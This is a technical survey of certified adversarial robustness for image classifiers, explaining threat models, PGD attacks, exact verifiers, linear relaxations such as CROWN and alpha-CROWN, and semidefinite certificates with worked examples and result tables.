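# Certified adversarial robustness through convex relaxations and interval bound propagation

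## What a robustness certificate proves, and why exact proofs were too slow

Research on certified adversarial robustness aims to prove that no change to a given input, within a stated limit, can alter a neural network's answer. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes how Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention. They made small changes to the pixels of images that a state-of-the-art classifier labelled correctly, and the classifier gave the altered images different labels even though they looked the same to a human.

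Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network misread 1.07% of the unaltered test images, and 81.68% after an attack that could shift each pixel by at most a tenth of the range from black to white.

Most methods for proving that such attacks must fail go back to 2017 and 2018. They all replace an exact question that takes too long to answer with an easier one whose answer may understate the network's robustness but never overstates it.

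### The worst case inside a ball

A proof of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without one a claim of robustness often cannot be tested. Work in this field usually assumes an attacker who knows every weight of the network, succeeds by causing any wrong answer, and may move the input x₀ anywhere within an L_p ball of radius ε. That ball contains all inputs whose L_p distance from x₀ is at most ε. With the L_infinity norm, each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. The L_2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the L_1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes.

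A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the highest. The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the score of a rival class j, so the answer is right while every margin is positive. The attacker's best move solves

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; m_j(x),\qquad m_j(x)=f_y(x)-f_j(x).$$

If this minimum is positive for every rival, the network makes the same prediction for every input in the ball, and a proof of this is a certificate for x₀. Certified error is the percentage of test inputs that the network misclassifies or that lack a certificate, and certified accuracy is 100% minus certified error.

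An attack bounds the same minimum from above. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. Each success is a real adversarial example, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, so the error PGD causes is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. On Wong and Kolter's ordinary MNIST network, a one-step gradient attack produced 50.01% error and PGD produced 81.68%, so the weaker attack alone would have made the network look far more robust than it was.

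Many defences seemed effective until stronger attacks broke them. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, was one such defence, broken by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Wong and Kolter note that many of the defences in papers at one leading conference were broken before the review period ended. Some defences only masked the gradients, which made adversarial examples harder for attacks to find but did not remove them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that tests of attack algorithms still often have methodological flaws.

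Even a careful attack on a small network can miss an adversarial example. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. At ε = 0.1, 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starting points fail to change the network's classification of an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same ε-ball finds a version that the network classifies as a two.

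### From a linear classifier to two neurons

For a linear classifier the worst case needs no search. The margin is m(x) = w·x + b, where w is the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of the rival. A change δ adds w·δ to it, and the most harmful δ in the ball gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} m(x_0+\delta)=m(x_0)-\varepsilon\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The L_q norm here is called the dual norm of L_p. For an L_infinity ball it is the L_1 norm, because the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and each pixel i lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the weights average 0.02 in absolute value and ε is 0.1, the margin drops by about 1.57, even though no pixel has moved by more than 0.1.

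The same formula also completes the calculation for deep networks, once a method has bounded the network above and below by linear functions. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) use it as the last step of their CROWN method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

Getting to that last step is the difficulty, because a deep network is not linear. Most networks in this literature use the ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Two such neurons are enough to show what changes:

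$$a_1=x_1+x_2,\quad a_2=x_1-x_2,\quad m=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2)+2.3.$$

For the input (0.5, 0), an L_infinity ball of radius 1 lets x₁ range from −0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from −1 to 1. At the input itself, both neurons receive 0.5, their contributions cancel, and the margin is 2.3.

Two numbers are no further apart after a ReLU than before it. Since a₁ − a₂ = 2x₂ is at least −2, ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂) is also at least −2, and the margin cannot fall below 0.3. The point (1, −1) is in the ball and gives a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 2, so the margin there is exactly 0.3. The true worst margin is therefore 0.3, and the input is robust. Any sound method must return 0.3 or less here, and a method that returns a negative number fails to certify the input even though it is robust.

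Gradient attacks can fail even on this toy network. Small PGD steps from the centre of the ball reach a margin of 0.3. But if the attack starts at (−0.25, 0), both neurons receive −0.25 and output zero. The margin is constant around that point, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays at 2.3.

### Exact proofs and their price

The trick with differences is specific to this network. A general exact method has to consider both states of each ReLU, on and off. Over the ball, a₁ and a₂ each have pre-activation bounds l = −1.5 and u = 2.5. Because these bounds lie on either side of zero, both neurons are unstable, meaning the attacker can switch them on or off. There are four combinations, and the margin is linear within each. With both neurons on, the margin is 2x₂ + 2.3, which has a minimum of 0.3. With only the second on, it is 2.3 − (x₁ − x₂), which also has a minimum of 0.3. In the other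 two combinations, the margin never falls below 2.3.

Two unstable neurons give four cases to check, but n of them give 2ⁿ. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. Their solver, also called Reluplex, delays splitting neurons into cases. It gives each neuron one variable for its input and one for its output, and allows the pair to violate the ReLU relation temporarily while a linear-programming routine repairs violations one at a time. The solver splits a neuron into an on case and an off case only after that neuron has needed repair five times.

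They tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Delaying splits helped. The hardest property Reluplex proved took about 550,000 splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, but the proof still took 50 hours. The time needed to prove robustness around a single input varied widely with the radius. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1. These networks were tiny by the standards of image recognition, even in 2017. Work on the approach continues, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks.

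Integer programming is the other exact route. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a switch s that must be 0 or 1. If z is the neuron's input and y its output, they require

$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le u\,s,\quad y\le z-l(1-s).$$

Setting s = 0 forces y to zero, and s = 1 forces y to equal z. A commercial-grade solver then searches over the settings of the switches. Tjeng and colleagues found this two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, fast enough to determine for some networks whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test images had an adversarial example within the allowed radius. This made it possible to compare PGD's results with exact ones. The table gives their results for four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist perturbations of a different radius.

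| ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At the smallest radius PGD was nearly right. At the largest it missed adversarial examples for almost one image in ten.

Speed depended less on the size of the network than on how many neurons were unstable. The network in the first row has 4,804 ReLUs, of which about 121 were unstable for a typical image, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds per image. A network with the same design, trained on PGD examples instead, had about 546 unstable neurons and took 136 seconds. On a 500-neuron network with about 298 unstable, the solver often hit its 20-minute limit, so it could only place the worst-case error between 14.36% and 30.81%. Verifiers had improved by 2021, but *Is Certifying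 ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites some that still needed up to five minutes per input to settle at most 80% of cases on a small residual network.

Even 3.5 seconds per image is too slow for training. One pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about two and a half days, and Wong and Kolter trained for 100 passes.

The alternative is to give up exactness but keep soundness. If the switch s can take any value between 0 and 1, the integer program becomes a linear program. The linear program allows every behaviour the real network has and some it does not, so its minimum is never above the true one. If even that minimum is positive, the certificate is valid. This is a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of values the network can reach with a larger convex set that is easier to optimise over. A verifier built this way is incomplete because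 it may fail on a robust input, whereas a complete verifier such as Reluplex always reaches an answer given enough time. Randomized smoothing is a separate method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and its guarantees are only probabilistic.

In theory, a loose bound may certify only a tiny fraction of the true safe radius. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) reports that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of it. But that result concerns the worst-case network, and a bound that is fast enough to compute at every training step can be used to train a network on which the bound is tight. This is called certified training, and it is the main reason to accept loose bounds.

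### What lies outside the ball

A certificate covers one input, one norm and one radius. Wong and Kolter acknowledged this limit, pointing to printed glasses that had fooled face recognition and to plain rotations that fool image classifiers. Neither change fits in a small L_infinity ball.

Gilmer and colleagues argued more generally that most papers on small perturbations studied "toy games" unconnected to any real security problem. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises the footage. The pirate can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and viewers will not mind, so the change does not have to be small.

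The usual reply is that robustness inside the ball is a minimum requirement. Carlini and colleagues concede that it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but argue that a network that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail outside it too. This argument is convincing when the attacker can set pixel values directly, because such an attacker can also make small changes. It is weaker when the attacker can only change what a camera captures, and Mangal and colleagues admit that the threat model also gives the attacker too much control, since it lets them change the input however they like within the ball.

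A better argument is that the ball is hard to replace with a measure of what humans see as similar. Nobody can write "looks the same to a human" as a formula, and if a second network judges the similarity, the attacker can fool both networks at once. Rotations are easier to deal with because each has an angle, and existing methods can handle a ball around that angle.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because wrong answers can have certificates too. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, even though most of its answers are wrong, and an adversarial example may itself lie in the middle of a certifiable region. Certified error counts wrong answers as failures, so this does no harm on a labelled test set, but the argument has some force in deployment, where nobody knows the right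 label.

This objection is weaker than it first seems. Suppose the network's answer on an input has a certificate of radius ε. If an attacker made that input by moving a clean one by ε or less, the clean input lies inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the answer. An adversarial example with a certificate must therefore be more than ε from the clean input, as Cullen and colleagues grant when they discuss attackers known to respect the bound. The objection is then the same as Gilmer's, that real attackers may not stay in the ball.

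Their warning about mismatched norms is more practical. An L_2 certificate of radius 1 on a 784-pixel image guarantees safety against L_infinity changes of only 1/28, or about 0.036 per pixel, because small changes to every pixel add up to a large L_2 distance. A user who reads "radius 1" without the norm could be badly misled. Cullen and colleagues fear that such misreadings will turn certificates into "security theater", with operators dropping other safeguards because they believe they have a guarantee. They support this prediction with an analogy to privacy guarantees that became advertising, rather than an example of a certified system that someone left exposed.

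## Linear relaxations from 2017: Wong and Kolter's outer polytope and CROWN

Relaxing the integer program's switches gives a linear program that is still too slow to solve during training. It has a variable for every neuron, and every image needs a separate program for each rival class. Wong and Kolter avoided the solver by showing that one backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes gradients, gives a valid lower bound on the program's minimum. CROWN later derived the same kind of bound more directly and extended it to activations other than the ReLU.

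### The triangle around a ReLU

Wong and Kolter define the adversarial polytope as the set of all score vectors the network can produce for inputs in the ball. This set is generally not convex, so they enclose it in a larger convex set and minimise the margin there.

They build the larger set neuron by neuron. Write a for the number that enters a ReLU, as in the two-neuron network, and z for the number that leaves it. The graph of a real ReLU is a bent line. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u, Wong and Kolter allow every pair (a, z) with

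$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

These inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex shape that contains the bent line between l and u. Allowing the switch in the integer program to be fractional gives the same inequalities. Neurons that are always on or always off need no triangle, because their graphs are straight. All the looseness therefore comes from unstable neurons, and it grows with the distance between l and u. Rüdiger Ehlers had used the same triangle in 2017, but only as one step inside an exact solver.

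In the two-neuron network, both neurons have l = −1.5 and u = 2.5, so the upper edge of each triangle is 0.625(a + 1.5). At the attacker's best point, (1, −1), the second neuron receives 2 and outputs 2, but the triangle allows outputs up to 2.1875. A larger output from this neuron lowers the margin, so the linear program's minimum is 0.1125, while the true worst margin is 0.3. The bound is less than half the true margin, but it is still positive, so it certifies the input.

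### One backward pass in place of a solver

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose optimal value is the best provable bound on the first. Each bound comes from multiplying every constraint by a weight and adding the results so that the neurons' values cancel, which leaves a number the margin cannot fall below. The best weights give the linear program's exact minimum. Any other permitted weights give a lower but still valid bound, so finding the best ones is unnecessary.

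Wong and Kolter's main result is that the dual has the form of a network run backwards. Let layer i compute aᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, and let c pick out the margin, with +1 for the correct class and −1 for the rival. Apart from a change of sign, their pass is

$$v_k=c,\qquad \hat v_i=W_i^{\top}v_{i+1},\qquad v_{i,j}=d_{i,j}\,\hat v_{i,j},$$

where d is 1 for a neuron that is always on, 0 for one that is always off, and u/(u − l) for an unstable one. Ordinary backpropagation differs only in that d is always 0 or 1. The bound on the margin is then

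$$\hat v_1\!\cdot x_0-\varepsilon\|\hat v_1\|_1+\sum_i v_{i+1}\!\cdot b_i+\sum_{\text{unstable }j} l_j\max(0,-v_j).$$

The first three terms together give the worst case of a linear classifier. The last term, which is never positive, accounts for the gap between the ReLU and the upper edge of its triangle. For another L_p ball, the only change is that the second term uses the dual of the L_p norm.

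In the full dual, the factor for an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient can be any α between 0 and 1. Wong and Kolter fix it at u/(u − l), which makes the pass linear and lets them handle a whole layer in matrix form.

On the two-neuron network, the pass starts with coefficients 1 and −1 on the two ReLUs. Multiplying them by 0.625 and going back through the first layer gives coefficients of 0 on x₁ and 1.25 on x₂. The centre of the ball has x₂ = 0, so the bound is 2.3 − 1.25 − 1.5 × 0.625 = 0.1125. Here the single pass gives the linear program's exact minimum.

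The calculation requires lower and upper limits, l and u, on every neuron's input. In the first hidden layer these are exact, because each neuron's input is a linear function of the image. For the second layer, Wong and Kolter treat each neuron's input as the network's output and run the same backward pass, once for the lower limit and once with the sign reversed for the upper. Those limits determine the triangles used to bound the third layer, and so on.

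Letting every neuron vary independently within its own interval takes less computation, and Wong and Kolter tested how much precision this loses. On a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, the true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. The convex set gave a range close to that, but the independent intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47.

### Training on the bound

Every step of this calculation is differentiable, including the one that finds l and u, so Wong and Kolter could train a network on the bound. For each training image, they compute the lower bound on every margin and put the negated bounds into the usual loss function in place of the scores. Training then minimizes an upper bound on the loss that any attack in the ball could cause. Some runs converged at ε = 0.1 only when the radius started at 0.05 and increased during the first half of training.

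The table compares ordinary training with certified training. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, and HAR is a data set for recognising human activities.

| Data set and ε | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
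| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | Certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

The bound certifies nothing on the ordinary image classifiers. After certified training, the error it certifies is within about three percentage points of the error PGD achieves. For MNIST, most of the remaining gap is probably slack in the bound. Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver and found a worst-case error of 4.38% for a network of the same size, trained for the same radius and with almost the same clean error.

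Training changes the network so that the relaxation loses little precision. In the trained MNIST network, few neurons were unstable, and about 90% of those in the last hidden layer were always off. Wong and Kolter also solved the linear program exactly on some images. Its minimum was very close to the one-pass bound on the certified network, but much further from it on ordinary and random networks.

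Robust training reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and clean error on Fashion-MNIST more than doubled. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting on that dataset and suspected that the network was too small for the task.

Training was also slow. The MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU, two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. Computing the bound on a neuron requires the L₁ norm of its coefficients on the input, so the method sends one vector through the network for every input dimension, 784 for MNIST, and another for every unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter called this completely infeasible for ImageNet, a benchmark of much larger photographs.

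### Estimating the norm with random numbers

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) removed most of this computation by estimating L₁ norms instead of calculating them exactly. The method multiplies each entry of a vector by an independent random number from a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and adds up the products. The sum also has a Cauchy distribution, and the median of its absolute value equals the vector's L₁ norm. Passing a few dozen random vectors through the network therefore gives an estimate of the norm, and a variation of the method estimates the term for unstable neurons. With a fixed number of random vectors, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units, whereas the exact calculation grows quadratically in the worst case.

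An estimate can be too optimistic, so it cannot serve as a proof. Wong and colleagues use it only in training and compute the exact bound at test time, when the computer no longer has to store gradients. With only ten random vectors, one pass over MNIST took less than a minute and under 700 megabytes of memory, and the test error was comparable to that of exact training.

They also derived the dual one operation at a time, so it covers networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layers. This let them train a residual network with 107,496 hidden units on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 2/255, two steps on the 256-level brightness scale, its certified error was 46.11% and its clean error 31.72%. The best earlier certified error at that radius was 80%. At 8/255, the radius most attack papers use, the same design had 78.22% certified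 error and 71.33% clean error. The best network trained against attacks had 53% error under the attacks of the time, about 25 points below that certified error, but without a proof.

The term ε‖v̂₁‖₁ is one reason for the poor clean accuracy. It penalizes the weights during training, and it pushed many filters to exactly zero, leaving capacity unused. Wong and colleagues responded with a cascade, a sequence of networks in which each handles only the inputs that earlier ones fail to certify. They reported that the cascade lowered certified error at 2/255 to 36.41% but raised clean error to 35.93%.

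The cascade's figure is less reliable than the single network's 46.11%, because the second network's certificate covers only its own answer. Even if the second network certifies the clean image, an attacker may be able to move the image to a nearby point where the first network certifies a different answer, which the cascade would then return.

### CROWN: a line above and a line below

Wong's two papers are about training new networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) instead asked how large a ball they could certify around an input to an existing network. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, presented in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, needs no duality. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), the lower one through the origin and the upper one along the top edge of the triangle. The resulting bound is the same as the one from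 Wong and Kolter's fixed factor. On small networks, Fast-Lin's certified radius was two to three times smaller than the exact radius from Reluplex, but it ran more than 10,000 times faster.

Zhang and colleagues generalised this in CROWN by allowing the two lines to have different slopes. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, CROWN replaces an output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and one that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is linear in that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the same substitution works again one layer further back. At the input, only a linear function remains:

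$$m(x)\ge w\cdot x+b\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in the ball},$$

and the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers gives the minimum of the right-hand side. CROWN finds l and u as Wong and Kolter do, treating each neuron in turn as an output. A binary search then finds the largest radius with a positive bound.

The procedure works for any activation function that can be bounded above and below by straight lines between l and u. The sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves that bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If l and u are both positive, the chord between the two end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. If both are negative, the reverse holds. If l is negative and u is positive, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve to the right of zero, while the lower line starts at the right end point and touches the curve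 to the left of zero. Another binary search finds the points of contact. Zhang and colleagues measured a computational overhead of only about 20% compared with ReLU networks.

For an unstable ReLU the upper line stays on the triangle's top edge, but the lower line can be αa for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is

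$$\tfrac12\left(\alpha\,l^2+(1-\alpha)\,u^2\right).$$

The area changes linearly with α, so its minimum is always at one of the two ends.

With this rule, the average certified radius was 19 to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. CROWN took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin, but it could certify an image on networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. The radii were still tiny. On the CIFAR-10 network, the L_infinity radius was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with CROWN, less than half of one step on the 256-level brightness scale. Certified training has a much larger effect. In Wong and Kolter's MNIST experiment, it raised the certified radius of correctly classified images from around 0.007 to 0.1.

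The looseness of a linear bound also depends on the weights. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, studied networks in which every layer has d neurons and every weight equals 1/dᵖ. Each layer multiplies the error from the first ReLUs by d¹⁻ᵖ, so as depth increases, the error shrinks toward zero if p is above 1 and grows without limit if p is below 1.

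Tang also proved that substituting all the way back to the input can give a worse bound than stopping at a middle layer and using the range of each neuron there. Those ranges never go below zero, because a ReLU's output is never negative, but a sloping lower line does. The proof uses specially built networks, parallel lines and crude interval bounds for l and u, so it does not show that this is common.

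### Choosing the slope

The two-neuron network shows how CROWN's rule can go wrong. The first ReLU has a positive weight and gets the lower line αa₁. The second has a negative weight and gets the upper line 0.625(a₂ + 1.5). Together they give

$$m\ge(\alpha-0.625)\,x_1+(\alpha+0.625)\,x_2+1.3625.$$

With Fast-Lin's α = 0.625, x₁ drops out of the bound, and the worst case is the 0.1125 found above, which is positive and so certifies the input. CROWN's rule sets α = 1 because u = 2.5 is larger than |l| = 1.5. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are then 0.375 and 1.625, and the bound falls to −0.45 at the corner (−0.5, −1), so CROWN fails to certify a robust input that Fast-Lin certifies.

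Yet CROWN's line is better by CROWN's own measure, the area between the line and the ReLU, which is 1.125 with slope 1 and 1.875 with slope 0.625. This measure treats each neuron separately, but the two neurons share their inputs. The terms in x₁ cancel when the slopes are equal. They do not cancel with slope 1, and the lower line puts the first neuron's output at −1.5 in that corner, where the real neuron outputs zero. The adaptive rule is a heuristic that did better on average in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but it offers no guarantee for a particular input.

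Since any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, we can search for the slope that gives the best one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this with the method now known as α-CROWN. They compute how the final bound changes with the slope of each unstable neuron, then adjust the slopes to raise the bound, keeping each between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron network, the bound is 0.5α − 0.2 for slopes up to 0.625 and 1.05 − 1.5α above that. Starting from CROWN's choice of 1, the search lowers α, and the bound becomes positive and certifies the input once α drops below 0.7. The bound reaches its maximum of 0.1125 at α = 0.625.

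These slopes are the free numbers in Wong and Kolter's dual, so with l and u fixed, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's minimum. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can do better because the l and u of later layers also depend on the slopes in earlier ones, so adjusting the slopes can shrink the triangles themselves. A linear program must keep its triangles fixed, because treating l and u as variables would make it non-linear. Xu and colleagues found that their optimised bounds soon became tighter than those from a linear program built from the initial l and u, and that computing them on a GPU was one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the program. The search takes more computation than CROWN alone because, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes, each step needs another full backward pass.

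These bounds were also fast enough to be useful for exact verification. Xu and colleagues split unstable neurons into on and off cases and bounded hundreds of cases at once on a GPU. Linear bounds alone cannot detect that some combinations of on and off are impossible, so the verifier calls a linear-programming solver when the bounds cannot settle a case, which keeps it complete. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier took 82 seconds on average and left 1.6% of problems unsolved after an hour. The best verifier based on linear programming took 1,846 seconds and left 18.4% unsolved.

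α-CROWN became the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026). That paper introduces new adjustable lines for activations other than the ReLU. They certified more inputs than α-CROWN both before and after optimisation, even for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU for which α-CROWN has custom-made lines, but they took longer to set up.

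## Semidefinite certificates and the limits of tightness, 2018 to 2026

Linear relaxations enclose each neuron separately, even when several neurons share the same inputs. Semidefinite programming can account for the links between such neurons. It optimises a linear function of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues, a property of any matrix of inner products between vectors. Semidefinite programs are convex, like linear programs, but much slower to solve.

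### A bound on the gradient

The first semidefinite certificate appeared at about the same time as Wong and Kolter's linear one. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, developed it for networks with one hidden layer. They started from the linear classifier, where an L_infinity change of size ε lowers the margin by at most ε times the L_1 norm of the weights. In a network the gradient takes the place of the weights, but it varies from point to point. Adding up the gradient along the straight line from x₀ to the altered input gives the exact change in the margin, so

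$$m(x)\ge m(x_0)-\varepsilon\max_{x'\text{ in the ball}}\|\nabla m(x')\|_1.$$

The maximum has to be taken over the whole ball because some of the broken defences had made the gradient small at the training images but left the margin sharply curved close to them.

With one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through the slope of each ReLU, which is 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let the slopes s take any values between 0 and 1, even combinations that no input in the ball produces. An L_1 norm ‖g‖₁ is also the largest value of t·g when every entry of t lies between −1 and 1. The bound becomes

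$$m(x)\ge m(x_0)-\varepsilon\max_{s\in[0,1]^h,\;t\in[-1,1]^d} t^{\top}W^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s,$$

where W holds the weights of the first layer and v the weights of the h hidden neurons in the margin. This quadratic program resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but in 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a semidefinite program that approximates it well.

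A change of variables first puts every unknown between −1 and 1. The semidefinite relaxation then replaces each number with a vector of length at most one, and each product of two numbers with an inner product. Real numbers correspond to vectors that all lie along one line. Letting the vectors point in any direction makes the problem convex and can only raise the maximum, so the bound on the margin stays valid.

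In the two-neuron network the gradient is (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂), and its L_1 norm is twice the larger slope, at most 2. The quadratic program therefore gives 2.3 − 2 = 0.3, the exact answer. After the change of variables the quantity to maximise is

$$\tfrac12\left[t_1(s_1-s_2)+t_2(2+s_1+s_2)\right].$$

The maximum of this is 2 with numbers but 1 + √2 with vectors, reached when s₁ and s₂ are at right angles. The semidefinite bound is therefore 2.3 − (1 + √2), or about −0.11, so it narrowly fails to certify an input that is robust.

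The program contains the network's weights but not the image, so one solution for each pair of classes serves the entire test set. Even so, a solver needed about ten minutes per pair and eight hours per network, which rules it out as a training step. The dual is much cheaper. Write M for the matrix of coefficients, D for its size and P for the matrix of inner products, so that the relaxed maximum is a quarter of max⟨M, P⟩. For any vector c,

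$$\max_P\langle M,P\rangle\le D\,\lambda^{+}_{\max}\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_j\max(c_j,0),$$

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Raghunathan and colleagues added the right-hand side to the training loss as a penalty and adjusted c together with the weights. Each step then needs only the top eigenvectors of a few matrices, which a standard iterative routine finds quickly. Since every c gives a valid bound, training also produces certificates as a by-product, and these were almost as good as the solver's.

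On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their network of 500 hidden neurons had 4.2% clean error and 35% certified error. PGD caused 15%.

### Certificates on networks trained for something else

Raghunathan and colleagues applied both the semidefinite and linear certificates to their own network, trained on the semidefinite bound, and to one of the same architecture that Wong and Kolter supplied, trained on their linear bound. The semidefinite certificate gave 35% certified error on the semidefinite-trained network and 93% on the linear-trained one. The linear certificate gave 99% and 26%, respectively. PGD caused 15% error on the semidefinite-trained network and 22% on the linear-trained one, so both resisted attack far better than the mismatched certificates guaranteed.

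Bounds of this kind are useful mainly on networks trained for them. The linear bound loses precision only at unstable neurons. For a typical image, 20% of the hidden neurons were unstable in the linear network and 75% in the semidefinite network. The gradient bound does not account for which slopes are possible near a particular image, so it is loose on a network whose gradient is small only around real images.

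This matters for anyone who wants to certify a network that someone else has trained. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, designed a second relaxation for that purpose, and it works for ReLU networks of any depth. It rests on the fact that z = ReLU(a) exactly when

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z(z-a)=0.$$

The last condition forces z to equal either 0 or a, and the first two require it to be the larger. The limits on an input, l ≤ x ≤ u, can also be written as a quadratic constraint, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The relaxation again replaces numbers with vectors and products with inner products.

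For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. The semidefinite relaxation gains its advantage when several neurons are considered together, which Raghunathan and colleagues explain with the same pair used here, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Once the input is fixed, the linear program lets each neuron's output vary within its own triangle, regardless of the other. In the semidefinite program, the two neurons are built from the same two input vectors, so moving one restricts the other. On the example network, the semidefinite bound is about 0.198, compared with 0.1125 from the linear program and a true margin of 0.3. For one hidden layer of n neurons with n inputs and random weights of ±1, they proved that the linear program's estimate of the largest output grows like n², while the semidefinite program's estimate grows no faster than n^1.5.

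They then tested three MNIST networks, none trained for the new relaxation. The figures come from 1,000 random test images at ε = 0.1 and differ slightly from those above.

| Method | Network trained on the gradient bound | Network trained on the linear bound | Network trained on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (error) | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradient bound (certified error) | 35% | 93% | Does not apply |
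| Linear program (certified error) | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Second semidefinite relaxation (certified error) | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The new relaxation did better on each network than the bound that network was trained for. On the first network, it even beat Tjeng and colleagues' time-limited exact solver, whose certified error was about 30%. Some of the images it could not certify are probably not robust. On the PGD-trained network, the average margin after a PGD attack was 4.5 for certified images and 1.2 for the rest, so a stronger attack might succeed on many of the uncertified images.

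The drawback is the solving time. One image took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with five for the linear program. Standard solvers could not handle convolutional networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

If semidefinite programs are too slow, one alternative is to spend more computation on linear ones. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) worked out how much that could help in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They considered every method that encloses each activation separately in a convex set between its pre-activation bounds, including Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN. For a ReLU, the smallest such set is the triangle, so the tightest possible method of this kind solves the triangle program exactly, after solving similar programs to find the bounds l and u for every neuron.

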